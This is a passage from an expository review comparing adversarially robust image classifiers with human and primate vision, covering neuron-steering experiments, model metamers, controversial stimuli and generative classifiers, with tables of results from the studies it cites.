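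Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that the paradox arises only if a few neurons in IT determine which object the animal sees. A system can be robust even if its parts are not, and vice versa. For example, if a decision depends on the average of 1,000 neurons, an alteration that shifts one of them by three standard deviations moves the average by only 0.003 of a neuron's standard deviation. They also point out that the experiment didn't test whether the monkey mistook one object for another, and they assume that the monkey didn't. Their reply seems right, and it means that the robustness of single neurons is little guide to which features an animal uses to recognise things, and that the similar sensitivity of IT neurons and robust units is weak evidence that the two respond to the same features.

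### Steering neurons with robust networks

A better test is whether a network can predict which alterations will drive a particular neuron. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried this in three monkeys, typically recording from ten IT sites at a time. On the first day, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses. On the second day, they showed new photographs, altered in ways that the fitted network predicted would raise activity at chosen sites and leave the others unchanged.

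Activity typically rose by 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. A site's normal range spans about four standard deviations. The rise was about 2.6 times the size of the unintended effects, or 4.9 times after averaging over pictures. In another test, the researchers drew the MIT logo by raising neural activity at different combinations of six sites in turn, and the recorded pattern was recognisable.

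Success at this level requires the network to share many of the neurons' sensitivities. But the fitted network consistently predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed, and the experiment did not include a standard network for comparison. The researchers could barely see the alterations, and they suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception. If so, some of the features that drive these neurons may make no difference to what an animal sees.

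Prince, Wang and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025). They recorded from face-responsive parts of IT in two monkeys and fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to the responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten pictures in 11 steps, from a version predicted to suppress a recording site's activity to one predicted to increase it strongly, and measured how closely the real responses followed the steps.

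| Network used to design the pictures | Average correlation, first monkey | Average correlation, second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

Each average covers only five sites, which the researchers chose for their reliability, but the gap is large in both animals. When viewed by eye, the robust network's changes appeared to emphasise the contours of faces, while the standard network's appeared to emphasise textures such as hair and fur. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a broader test with five monkeys, ten networks and earlier visual areas as well as IT. Robust versions of two quite different architectures steered neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 for some sites, although nearly all the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

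Brain imaging results are consistent with the recordings. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that robust networks are better than standard ones at capturing the directions in which small image changes affect the brain. Standard networks can still be useful for this purpose. In *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard network to face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to alter pictures. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, both people and monkeys responded to the altered pictures as predicted. The alterations had ℓ2 lengths of 21 to 43, which Guo and colleagues describe as clearly visible.

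### Why standard networks steer so badly

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the difference between robust and standard networks may come from errors in the models fitted to neurons, rather than from robust networks using features more like the brain's. To predict a neuron's response, a fitted model multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. To steer the neuron, researchers change the picture in the direction of the weights. Natural images vary very little in some directions, especially those made of fine detail, so the recordings barely constrain the weights there. Large errors in those weights hardly affect the predictions, but they dominate the changes made to the picture.

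In the earlier example with two numbers, x₂ is always 0 in real pictures, so a model that computes x₁ + 5x₂ perfectly predicts a neuron that responds only to x₁. But a step of length 1 in the direction of the model's weights mostly changes x₂, which doesn't affect the neuron, and changes x₁ by only about 0.2. For a model that computes x₁ alone, a step of the same length changes x₁ by 1, so the neuron's response changes about five times as much.

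One of the group's findings supports this account. Some networks whose image changes failed to steer neurons could still predict which images made with other networks would succeed. These networks must therefore have contained much of the relevant information, even though their own changes went mostly in useless directions. The account concerns models fitted to neurons, but the same reasoning may apply to people's answers in the nine-class experiment. The standard network's changes could have failed to sway those answers even if the network uses some of the same shapes as people to classify ordinary photographs.

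## Whether images that robust networks treat as the same look the same to people

The experiments that steered people and neurons tested sensitivity, or whether a change that affects a network also affects the person or neuron. Researchers run the opposite test, for invariance, by changing a picture drastically in ways that don't affect the network and checking whether people still see the same thing. If a network and a person use the same features, they should be insensitive to the same changes.

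A network can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose people recognise cats by their ears and whiskers, while a network uses the ears and the background. An alteration that makes the network output "cat" adds ears, so it sways people too. But another picture could keep the ears and the background and replace the whiskers with random marks. The network's features would have the same values, while people might no longer see a cat.

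Failing the invariance test therefore shows that a network lacks something people use, but the test cannot detect extra features that only the network uses. A network that used the ears, the whiskers and the background would pass, because any picture that matched all three would contain everything people need. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that even a system that copied its input unchanged would pass.

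A robust network gives the same label to pictures that people cannot tell apart. The invariance test measures a different property, which is whether people give the same label to pictures that the network treats as the same. A network can have either property without the other.

### How to make a model metamer

Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for stimuli that differ physically but look identical. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can appear to be exactly the same colour, for example, because human colour vision depends on only three types of sensor. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network. It is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activations in one layer as a given photograph. Feather and colleagues made them as follows:

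1. Show the photograph to the network and record the activations A of all the units in the chosen layer.
2. Start a new picture from faint random noise around a middle grey.
3. Compute the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ is the list of activations for the new picture.
4. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat for 24,000 steps.

Engstrom and colleagues had used much the same search to recover pictures from a network's representation. The search does not favour pictures that look natural or pictures that look unlike the photograph.

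A metamer that matches a photograph at one layer also matches it at every later layer, so the network gives both the same label. It need not match at earlier layers. Each layer can discard differences that later layers cannot recover, so a metamer for a late layer can differ more from the photograph.

A metamer's activations never match the photograph's exactly. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the photograph's label and its activations matched the photograph's more closely than chance on each of three measures of similarity. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training examples.

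### What people recognise

The experiment used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 classes such as bear, boat, chair and clock. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and clicked one of 16 class icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people identified 88.8% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

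Feather and colleagues began with ten standard networks, three of which had ranked among the top four on a benchmark for predicting responses in the primate visual system. For all ten, people's accuracy at recognising the metamers fell with each successive layer and was near chance by the last. The networks, however, classified their own metamers as accurately as real photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's errors followed no detectable pattern.

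Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on pictures with altered textures. The latter networks rely more on shape, so a preference for texture doesn't explain the failure. The problem extends to hearing, where metamers from networks that recognise spoken words sounded like noise when the researchers matched a late layer.

In tests of five adversarially trained vision networks, people recognised each network's metamers significantly more often than those of the matching standard network. Training on random changes of the same size brought no such benefit, so the gain must come from training on worst-case changes. Favouring smooth pictures during the search for metamers also made one standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but by less than adversarial training did.

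Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The results also look better than they would with a longer list of labels, because participants chose from only 16 icons.

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of adversarial training with two easier tasks. They also made each image by starting from noise and adjusting it to match a network's activations for a photograph. In one task, participants judged whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. In the other, they matched it to one of three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The robust networks had ℓ2 budgets of 3 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10.

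| Dataset and architecture | Photograph chosen over noise, robust | Photograph chosen over noise, standard | Correct match among three, robust | Correct match among three, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 99.5% | 5.3% | 99.5% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 95.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 98.7% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 42.4% |
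| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 96.0% | 0.2% | 97.5% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 82.0% | 0.2% | 84.5% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 38.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 33.8% |

These differences are very large. Even when the researchers picked three ImageNet photographs that looked alike, people matched 97.1% of the robust ResNet50's pictures correctly. The robust VGG16 for CIFAR-10 is an exception. It had the same kind of training and the same budget as the other CIFAR-10 networks, yet people usually thought its pictures looked more like noise, so the architecture evidently matters as well as the training.

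The tasks are also easy. People would choose a blur with roughly the right colours over noise, and could often use it to pick out the right photograph from three. The high percentages are therefore compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that people often can't name what a robust network's metamer shows.

### More robust does not mean more recognisable

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues compared the two across 26 vision networks, using metamers from the final layer, and found a rank correlation of 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks of varying robustness, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

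With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so more robust networks may still have somewhat more recognisable metamers. But the relationship is too weak to infer one property from the other.

LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet are modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. LowpassAlexNet blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents the false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too coarsely. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain and adds noise to their outputs during training. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly those from the middle layers.

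How well a network predicts brain activity was no better a guide to whether people could recognise its images. The correlation was modest at best and not significant in any of the four visual areas that Feather and colleagues checked. In the monkey recordings, how well a network predicted neurons' activity was also a poor guide to how well it could steer that activity.

### Quirks of individual networks

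People might fail to recognise a network's metamers because people and networks differ in general, or because that particular network has a quirk. To test which, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised.

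Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. If robust networks had instead learned new invariances that other networks lacked, their metamers should have been no easier for other networks to recognise than those of standard networks.

This weakens one argument that robust features are the same as the features people use. People might recognise robust networks' metamers more easily because those networks use more of the same features people do. But robust networks might also have fewer quirks, which would make their metamers easier for any other observer, human or artificial, to recognise. Nakkiran's experiments showed that some adversarial examples exploit a single network's excessive sensitivity. These metamers seem to exploit the opposite fault, a single network's insensitivity to something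 that other observers detect.

If the quirks of individual networks are the main problem, a picture that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because the networks are unlikely to share those quirks. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted the picture for ten steps to match one network, then moved on to the next, cycling through the group for 40,000 steps in total.

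A group of four standard convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even from late layers, without adversarial training. Averaged over the groups tested, other networks recognised 41.9% of late-layer metamers, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments. The researchers also generated metamers by matching the middle layers of 100 random groups of two to ten networks, and other networks recognised 75.1% of these on average. Groups that included a particular robust network usually did a little better than groups that didn't, by up to 11.8 percentage points.

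This is good evidence that matching several networks cancels out many of their quirks. It is weaker evidence about people, because the images were evaluated with other networks and automatic measures of image quality. One result suggests that these can be poor substitutes for human judgement. Groups of robust transformers (networks that use self-attention) produced pictures that looked remarkably natural, yet other networks often failed to recognise them.

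### Looking for metamers that people see differently

A search that starts from noise finds only some of the pictures that a network treats as the same. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the search so that it also rewarded pictures for looking different from the photograph. It minimises

‖g(x) − g(xₜ)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ − λ · d(x, xₜ),

where g gives the network's activations, xₜ is the photograph and x is the new picture. The function d is a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to people, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

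With this search, agreement with human perception fell close to zero for every network, including the robust ones. The robust ResNet50's score of 99.5% therefore measures agreement on the images that an unguided search tends to find. The same network gives nearly the same activations to other pictures that look nothing like the photograph. These results call for some caution because Feather and colleagues found that adding a second goal to the search tends to make the activations match less closely.

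Adding the opposite goal, a preference for natural-looking pictures, makes even standard networks seem more aligned with people. Nanda and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier researchers disagreed, and they recommend the plain search for comparing networks, which is sensible because a test that every network fails can't rank them. But the claim that robust features are the same as human features covers everything a network ignores, so the failures found by the guided search count against it.

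Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found similar failures by matching only a network's confidence in its answer. They might start with a photograph of a goose and change it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. Before each step, they remove the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence in "goose", then make a tiny correction afterwards if confidence has dropped. The final picture looks almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still labels it "goose" with high confidence.

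They did this for every pairing of five randomly chosen photographs, and it worked with both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With the adversarially trained network, faint traces of the original photograph sometimes remained.

These pictures are less novel than they may seem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance can produce the same picture if the size of the change doesn't matter. The final picture differs enormously from the goose without changing the network's classification, but it is also an ordinary adversarial example relative to the terrier. The step-by-step method adds a route from the goose to the final picture. Any blend of the two also gives high confidence in "goose", so the pictures that the network accepts form a large connected region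 rather than just isolated errors.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measured directly which differences people miss, whereas the methods above start from what a network ignores. It used a robust ResNet50 only to choose ways of altering a picture, each based on the texture statistics of an early, middle or late layer. Participants saw the original and an altered version in random order, then saw one of them again and said which it matched. The program used their answers to generate new alterations, closing in on the point where people could just see a difference.

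People were less sensitive to alterations based on the early layer than to those based on the late one. This suggests that the robust network's early layers detect differences in texture that people miss. Metamers cannot reveal this mismatch because they differ only in ways the network does not detect. The finding is about whether two textures look identical, so it provides little evidence about which features people use to recognise objects.

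### The size of the set a network calls "cat"

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure the size of the set of pictures that a network treats alike. For each class, they took the set of all pictures that the network labels as that class with more than 90% confidence and estimated its dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary. To collect examples, they started from random pixel values and altered them until the network's confidence passed 90%.

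Their main estimate, the participation ratio, is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. If the pictures vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in two directions with variances of 4 and 0.25, it is only 1.12, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction.

For CIFAR-10, the set for a standard network had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class had about 10. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring examples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The gap was even wider for ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50's sets had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528 and the photographs had about 20. For CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, the set of pictures matched to a string of random letters had about as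 many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

They argue that this explains why standard networks are so easy to fool. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every possible picture, so a small change to any picture can reach it. In their simplified model, each direction in which the set doesn't extend adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random picture. Having 3,000 fewer dimensions therefore adds about 500 to this squared distance, although the set's width in the remaining directions also matters.

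Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks, or 25 times the figure for photographs. The neighbour-based estimate for these networks was at least 150.

The examples were recognisable only when the dimension was low. One network had a robust accuracy of 71.07% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and its examples included a recognisable deer, dog and horse, from classes with dimensions of 80, 133 and 140. Another had a lower but still substantial robust accuracy of 43.21%, but its classes had dimensions of 1,397 to 3,016 and none of its examples was recognisable.

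The comparison with people is less direct than it appears from the numbers, because it uses photographs to represent every image that people would call a cat. Nobody has measured that larger set, which includes drawings, cats in impossible colours and cats seen through heavy grain. Strictly, the set has all 3,072 dimensions, because people still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel value.

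But such slight changes have little effect on the participation ratio. Suppose a set of photographs varies equally in 10 directions, with a variance of 19 in each. Adding random grain with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13. Grain of that strength would therefore not close the gap with even the most robust networks. Drawings and strange colours might narrow it, but by an unknown amount.

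The method of collecting examples also affects the result. A standard network becomes confident after only a slight change to random noise, so its examples are still mostly noise, and noise varies in every direction. This is a failure of the network, since nobody would call those pictures cats. But the link between dimension and robustness partly results from the method, because the search must move farther from the noise to make a robust network confident.

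The 90% confidence cutoff also matters, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test pictures they classify correctly. Their measured sets therefore leave out many real photographs and consist of pictures that produce unusually high confidence.

### Robust networks that ignore changes people notice

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to excessive invariance in standard networks. They built a reversible network that turns a picture into 1,000 class scores and a long list of other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the class scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second but had exactly the same class scores as the first. A gradient-based search produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152.

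They trace the problem partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the picture that indicates it. If ears are enough to identify every cat in the training set, training doesn't push the network to learn about whiskers.

Robust training can make networks more likely to miss changes that matter to people. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues then tested this with human labels for handwritten digits. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a network that is too robust still classifies it as a 3.

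To make such pictures automatically, they took a digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then copied over as few of the differences as they could. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the change. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. All forty agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so the originals were not ambiguous.

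An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55 of the 100 pictures in which it changed only a limited number of pixels, typically about 25. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 (an ℓ∞ limit), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of those made by hand succeeded.

The most telling result comes from a network proven to give at least 87% of test digits their correct original label under any alteration within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, it gave the original digit's label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the alterations made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original label, which is no longer the right one for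 many of these pictures.

The next table shows how often other networks gave the new label, counting only pictures for which people had changed their answer.

| Network | A few changed pixels | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The samples are small, with only about 20 pictures in the ℓ∞ 0.3 column, but both robust networks did worse than the standard one in every column.

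For a budget of 0.4, this is strong evidence against both directions of the claim that robust features are the same as the features humans use. The strokes people use to tell a 3 from a 5 are not robust, because an adversary can redraw them. The guaranteed network must therefore rely on other features that survive the adversary's changes and that people don't use.

The effect also appears with smaller budgets, although defenders of the claim can fairly object, as with the whiskers example, that the budget is too large in the extreme cases. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with a range of smaller budgets, and even those with budgets below 0.1 were worse than a standard network at detecting that a digit had changed. The test alterations were, however, larger than any used in training those networks.

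Nobody has run the same experiment on people using photographs, where the allowed changes are usually far smaller. But Tramèr and colleagues cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and other researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to resist changes of 32/255.

Training networks on more of the changes that should not affect the label is a partial remedy. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's more often. Networks trained with large perturbation budgets still matched people's labels less often than a network with no defence.

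## How people classify images on which robust networks disagree

On ordinary photographs, good networks mostly give the same labels even if they rely on different features, so these photographs are a poor way to find out which network classifies most like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because people tend to photograph their pets with phones, while wildlife photographers use professional cameras. Such a network could be more accurate than one that relies on the animals themselves, but classify less like a person.

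Their solution is to build images that two networks confidently label differently, which they call controversial stimuli. If one network labels an image "3" and the other labels it "7", at most one of them can match what a person sees, and both are wrong if the person sees only a scribble. Each image is therefore evidence against at least one network, and researchers don't have to decide the correct label beforehand. In an adversarial attack they do, because the attack assumes that a small change doesn't alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues used redrawn digits to show that this assumption can fail.

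### Digits and small photographs

To build an image that network A labels "3" and network B labels "7", Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score

min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) },

where p_A(3) is the probability that network A gives to the image containing a 3. The score is only as high as its lowest term, so A must be confident that there is a 3 and no 7, and B must be confident of the reverse. They counted a search as successful if the score reached 0.75. They also changed the networks' outputs so that each network could report several digits or none, as a person might.

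The first experiment used nine networks that classify handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Images on which two standard networks disagreed looked meaningless. When one of the two had ℓ2 adversarial training, traces of recognisable digits appeared, and people tended to see the digit that the robust network assigned to the image. The ℓ2-trained network ranked fourth of the nine at predicting people's ratings, and a network trained against an ℓ∞ adversary was in the weaker group below it.

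In the second experiment, 60 people judged small pictures built with seven CIFAR-10 networks. The two robust networks predicted their judgements better than the three standard networks. This is good evidence that robust training can make a network's answers more like people's, even on images that look nothing like its training pictures.

Images on which two robust networks disagreed were less useful, because people often couldn't recognise anything in them. Reznik and colleagues accept that a network differs from people when it confidently labels a meaningless pattern. But they argue that this reveals little about where the network's boundary between two classes lies, since the network was trained to tell frogs from ships but not to tell either from a meaningless pattern. They therefore searched for images that robust networks would classify differently but that still looked like objects.

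### A thousand images between two classes

The search used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes from a list of random numbers and a class label. The label can be a mixture, so BigGAN can produce something between a lion and a golden retriever. For each image, the researchers did the following:

1. Choose two robust networks and give each a different target, such as "lion" for the first and "golden retriever" for the second.
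2. Propose 22 sets of 130 numbers, of which 128 control the details of the picture and two control the mixture of classes.
3. Generate the pictures and compute −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(golden retriever) for each.
4. Move the search towards the sets with the lowest values and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The quantity in the third step is close to zero only if both networks are confident. It is 0.21 if both probabilities are 0.9, but 2.31 if they are 0.99 and 0.1. The search uses only the networks' outputs, not their gradients, so uninformative gradients don't prevent it from finding a network's mistakes.

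The four networks were the high-performing ImageNet networks described at the start, all trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The eight classes were four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). There were three images for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target labels, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

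People largely agreed with one another. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network's images were counted. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the images aimed at it: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The rates were similar when people were certain of their answer (48.0% to 52.6%) or when all ten gave the same answer (45.3% to 54.5%).

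### Why the targeted networks averaged 50%

These four figures average 50.0%, as they would if participants had guessed at random, but the design of the experiment guarantees that average. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, and participants have to choose one of the two. Each choice therefore matches exactly one network, so the pair averages 50% whatever people see.

No network outperformed the others. To check that one could have, Reznik and colleagues replaced people's answers with simulated ones based on a single network's predictions, adding enough randomness to match the disagreement among real participants. That network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images aimed at it. If one of the four had classified like a person and scored about 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

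If two networks match people equally often on the images where they disagree, that doesn't show how often they are wrong overall. Suppose that each network matches people on 95% of generated images and that they make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 9.5% of the images, and each matches people on half of those. If each matched people on only 70% of images, they would disagree on 42%, and each would again match people on half of those. The search selects only images on which the networks disagree, so it gives 50% in both cases.

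The test is also harsher on networks than on people. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that biological vision may have quirks too, which are hard to find because researchers can't easily run such a search on an individual person. The targeted images are strong evidence that robust networks make confident mistakes on pictures that ten out of ten people label the same way, but poor evidence of how much networks and people differ in general.

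### Images aimed at other networks

Networks that were not used to make an image give a better measure of that distance. Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on images made with the other three. They then tested 17 more networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, on all 1,008 images.

| What predicts a person's choice between the two labels | Share of choices predicted |
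|---|---|
| A network the image was aimed at | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks, on images aimed at the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust networks | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| Majority vote of the nine other people | 85.9% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the average robust network gets slightly more than halfway from there to the level at which two people agree. The remaining gap of 14.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which people or images the study included. Agreement on typical pictures is probably higher, because every image in this set was chosen because two robust networks disagreed on it.

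The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If robust training led every network to use the same features as people and combine them in the same way, the networks should agree with one another about as often as people agree with one another. Each targeted mistake also seems largely specific to one network, since other robust networks usually gave the label that people chose. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that many of the differences a network ignores are ones that other networks respond to.

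Greater robustness wasn't associated with better agreement with people. Accuracy under a strong attack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% among the 17 networks. Agreement's correlations with robustness, ordinary accuracy and network size were between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With only 17 networks, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. But among the original four, ResNet-101 was the least robust and Swin-L the most, and ResNet-101 matched people significantly more often on images aimed at other networks. The two also differ in architecture and training schedule, so robustness may not be the cause.

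All 21 networks were robust, so the experiment can't show whether robust training had brought them closer to people than standard networks are. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that it probably had.

### The same features with different weights

A person and a network can classify these images differently even if they use the same features. Suppose both tell golden retrievers from lions by face and fur, with each feature scored +1 for a retriever and −1 for a lion. The person computes 0.7 × face + 0.3 × fur, and the network computes 0.4 × face + 0.6 × fur. In photographs, the face and fur always indicate the same animal, so the person and the network never disagree. For a generated picture with a retriever's face and a lion's fur, the person's score is 0.4 and the network's is −0.2, so the person classifies it as a retriever and the network classifies it as a lion.

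A search through mixtures of two classes is likely to find many pictures with conflicting cues like these, so the disagreements may come from giving the same features different weights rather than from using different features. Researchers would have to change one feature at a time to tell these explanations apart.

The numbers support Reznik and colleagues' explanation that adversarial training constrains a network only very close to natural images. An adversary that changes all 150,528 values in a picture by 4/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. The constrained region therefore extends less than 5% of the way from one photograph to another.

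They infer that higher RobustBench scores alone shouldn't be expected to bring networks closer to people. That seems right, although robust training clearly has some influence at larger alteration sizes, since Gaziv and colleagues swayed people with alterations ten times as large as the limit used to train the network.

As in the steering experiments, the type of budget may matter. The ℓ2 network did better than the ℓ∞ network in the digit experiment, so networks trained against an ℓ2 adversary might have matched people more often here. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other definitions of robustness. The other main limits are the use of only eight classes and a single image generator, which produced some ambiguous or hard-to-describe forms. Participants had to pick one of two labels even if they saw neither object, but this can't explain the results for answers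 they were certain about.

### Classifiers that model what each class looks like

If robust training doesn't sufficiently determine how a network classifies images that lie between photographs, a different training goal might. An ordinary classifier learns p(label | image), the probability of each label given the picture. A generative classifier learns p(image | label), the probability of the picture given each label. It then chooses the label that makes the picture most probable, after allowing for how common each class is. It has to account for everything in the picture, so it can't rely on just one cue that separates cats from dogs.

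In the digit experiment, a generative network with a separate model of each digit best predicted people's ratings. For CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid network trained both to classify pictures and to model what they look like, which did better than a standard network with the same architecture. Kriegeskorte concludes in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that human vision combines quick classification with generative computation.

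The digit result supports this better than the CIFAR-10 result does. The hybrid's training also made it more robust to attacks, which could explain some of its advantage over the standard network. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. Standard networks also predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits better than the generative models did.

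Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, using three models built to generate pictures from text. To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they add noise to it and have the model remove the noise several times, each time with a different description, such as "a bad photo of a dog" or "a bad photo of a clock". They take the label from the description that gives the reconstruction closest to the original. The third model, Parti, computes the probability of the picture directly.

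They compared the models' answers with those of 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures, using accuracy and two other measures. Shape bias comes from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. It is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all those that follow either cue. Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same pictures wrong:

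κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures by chance. A κ of 0.31 would mean that they agree on 71%, and a κ of 0.43 that they agree on 76%.

Imagen had the highest error consistency with people of any model up to that time. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. They blurred the test pictures given to a version of CLIP, which is not generative.

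| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen (generative) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (generative) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti (generative) | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, a very large standard network | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
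| CLIP, pictures blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

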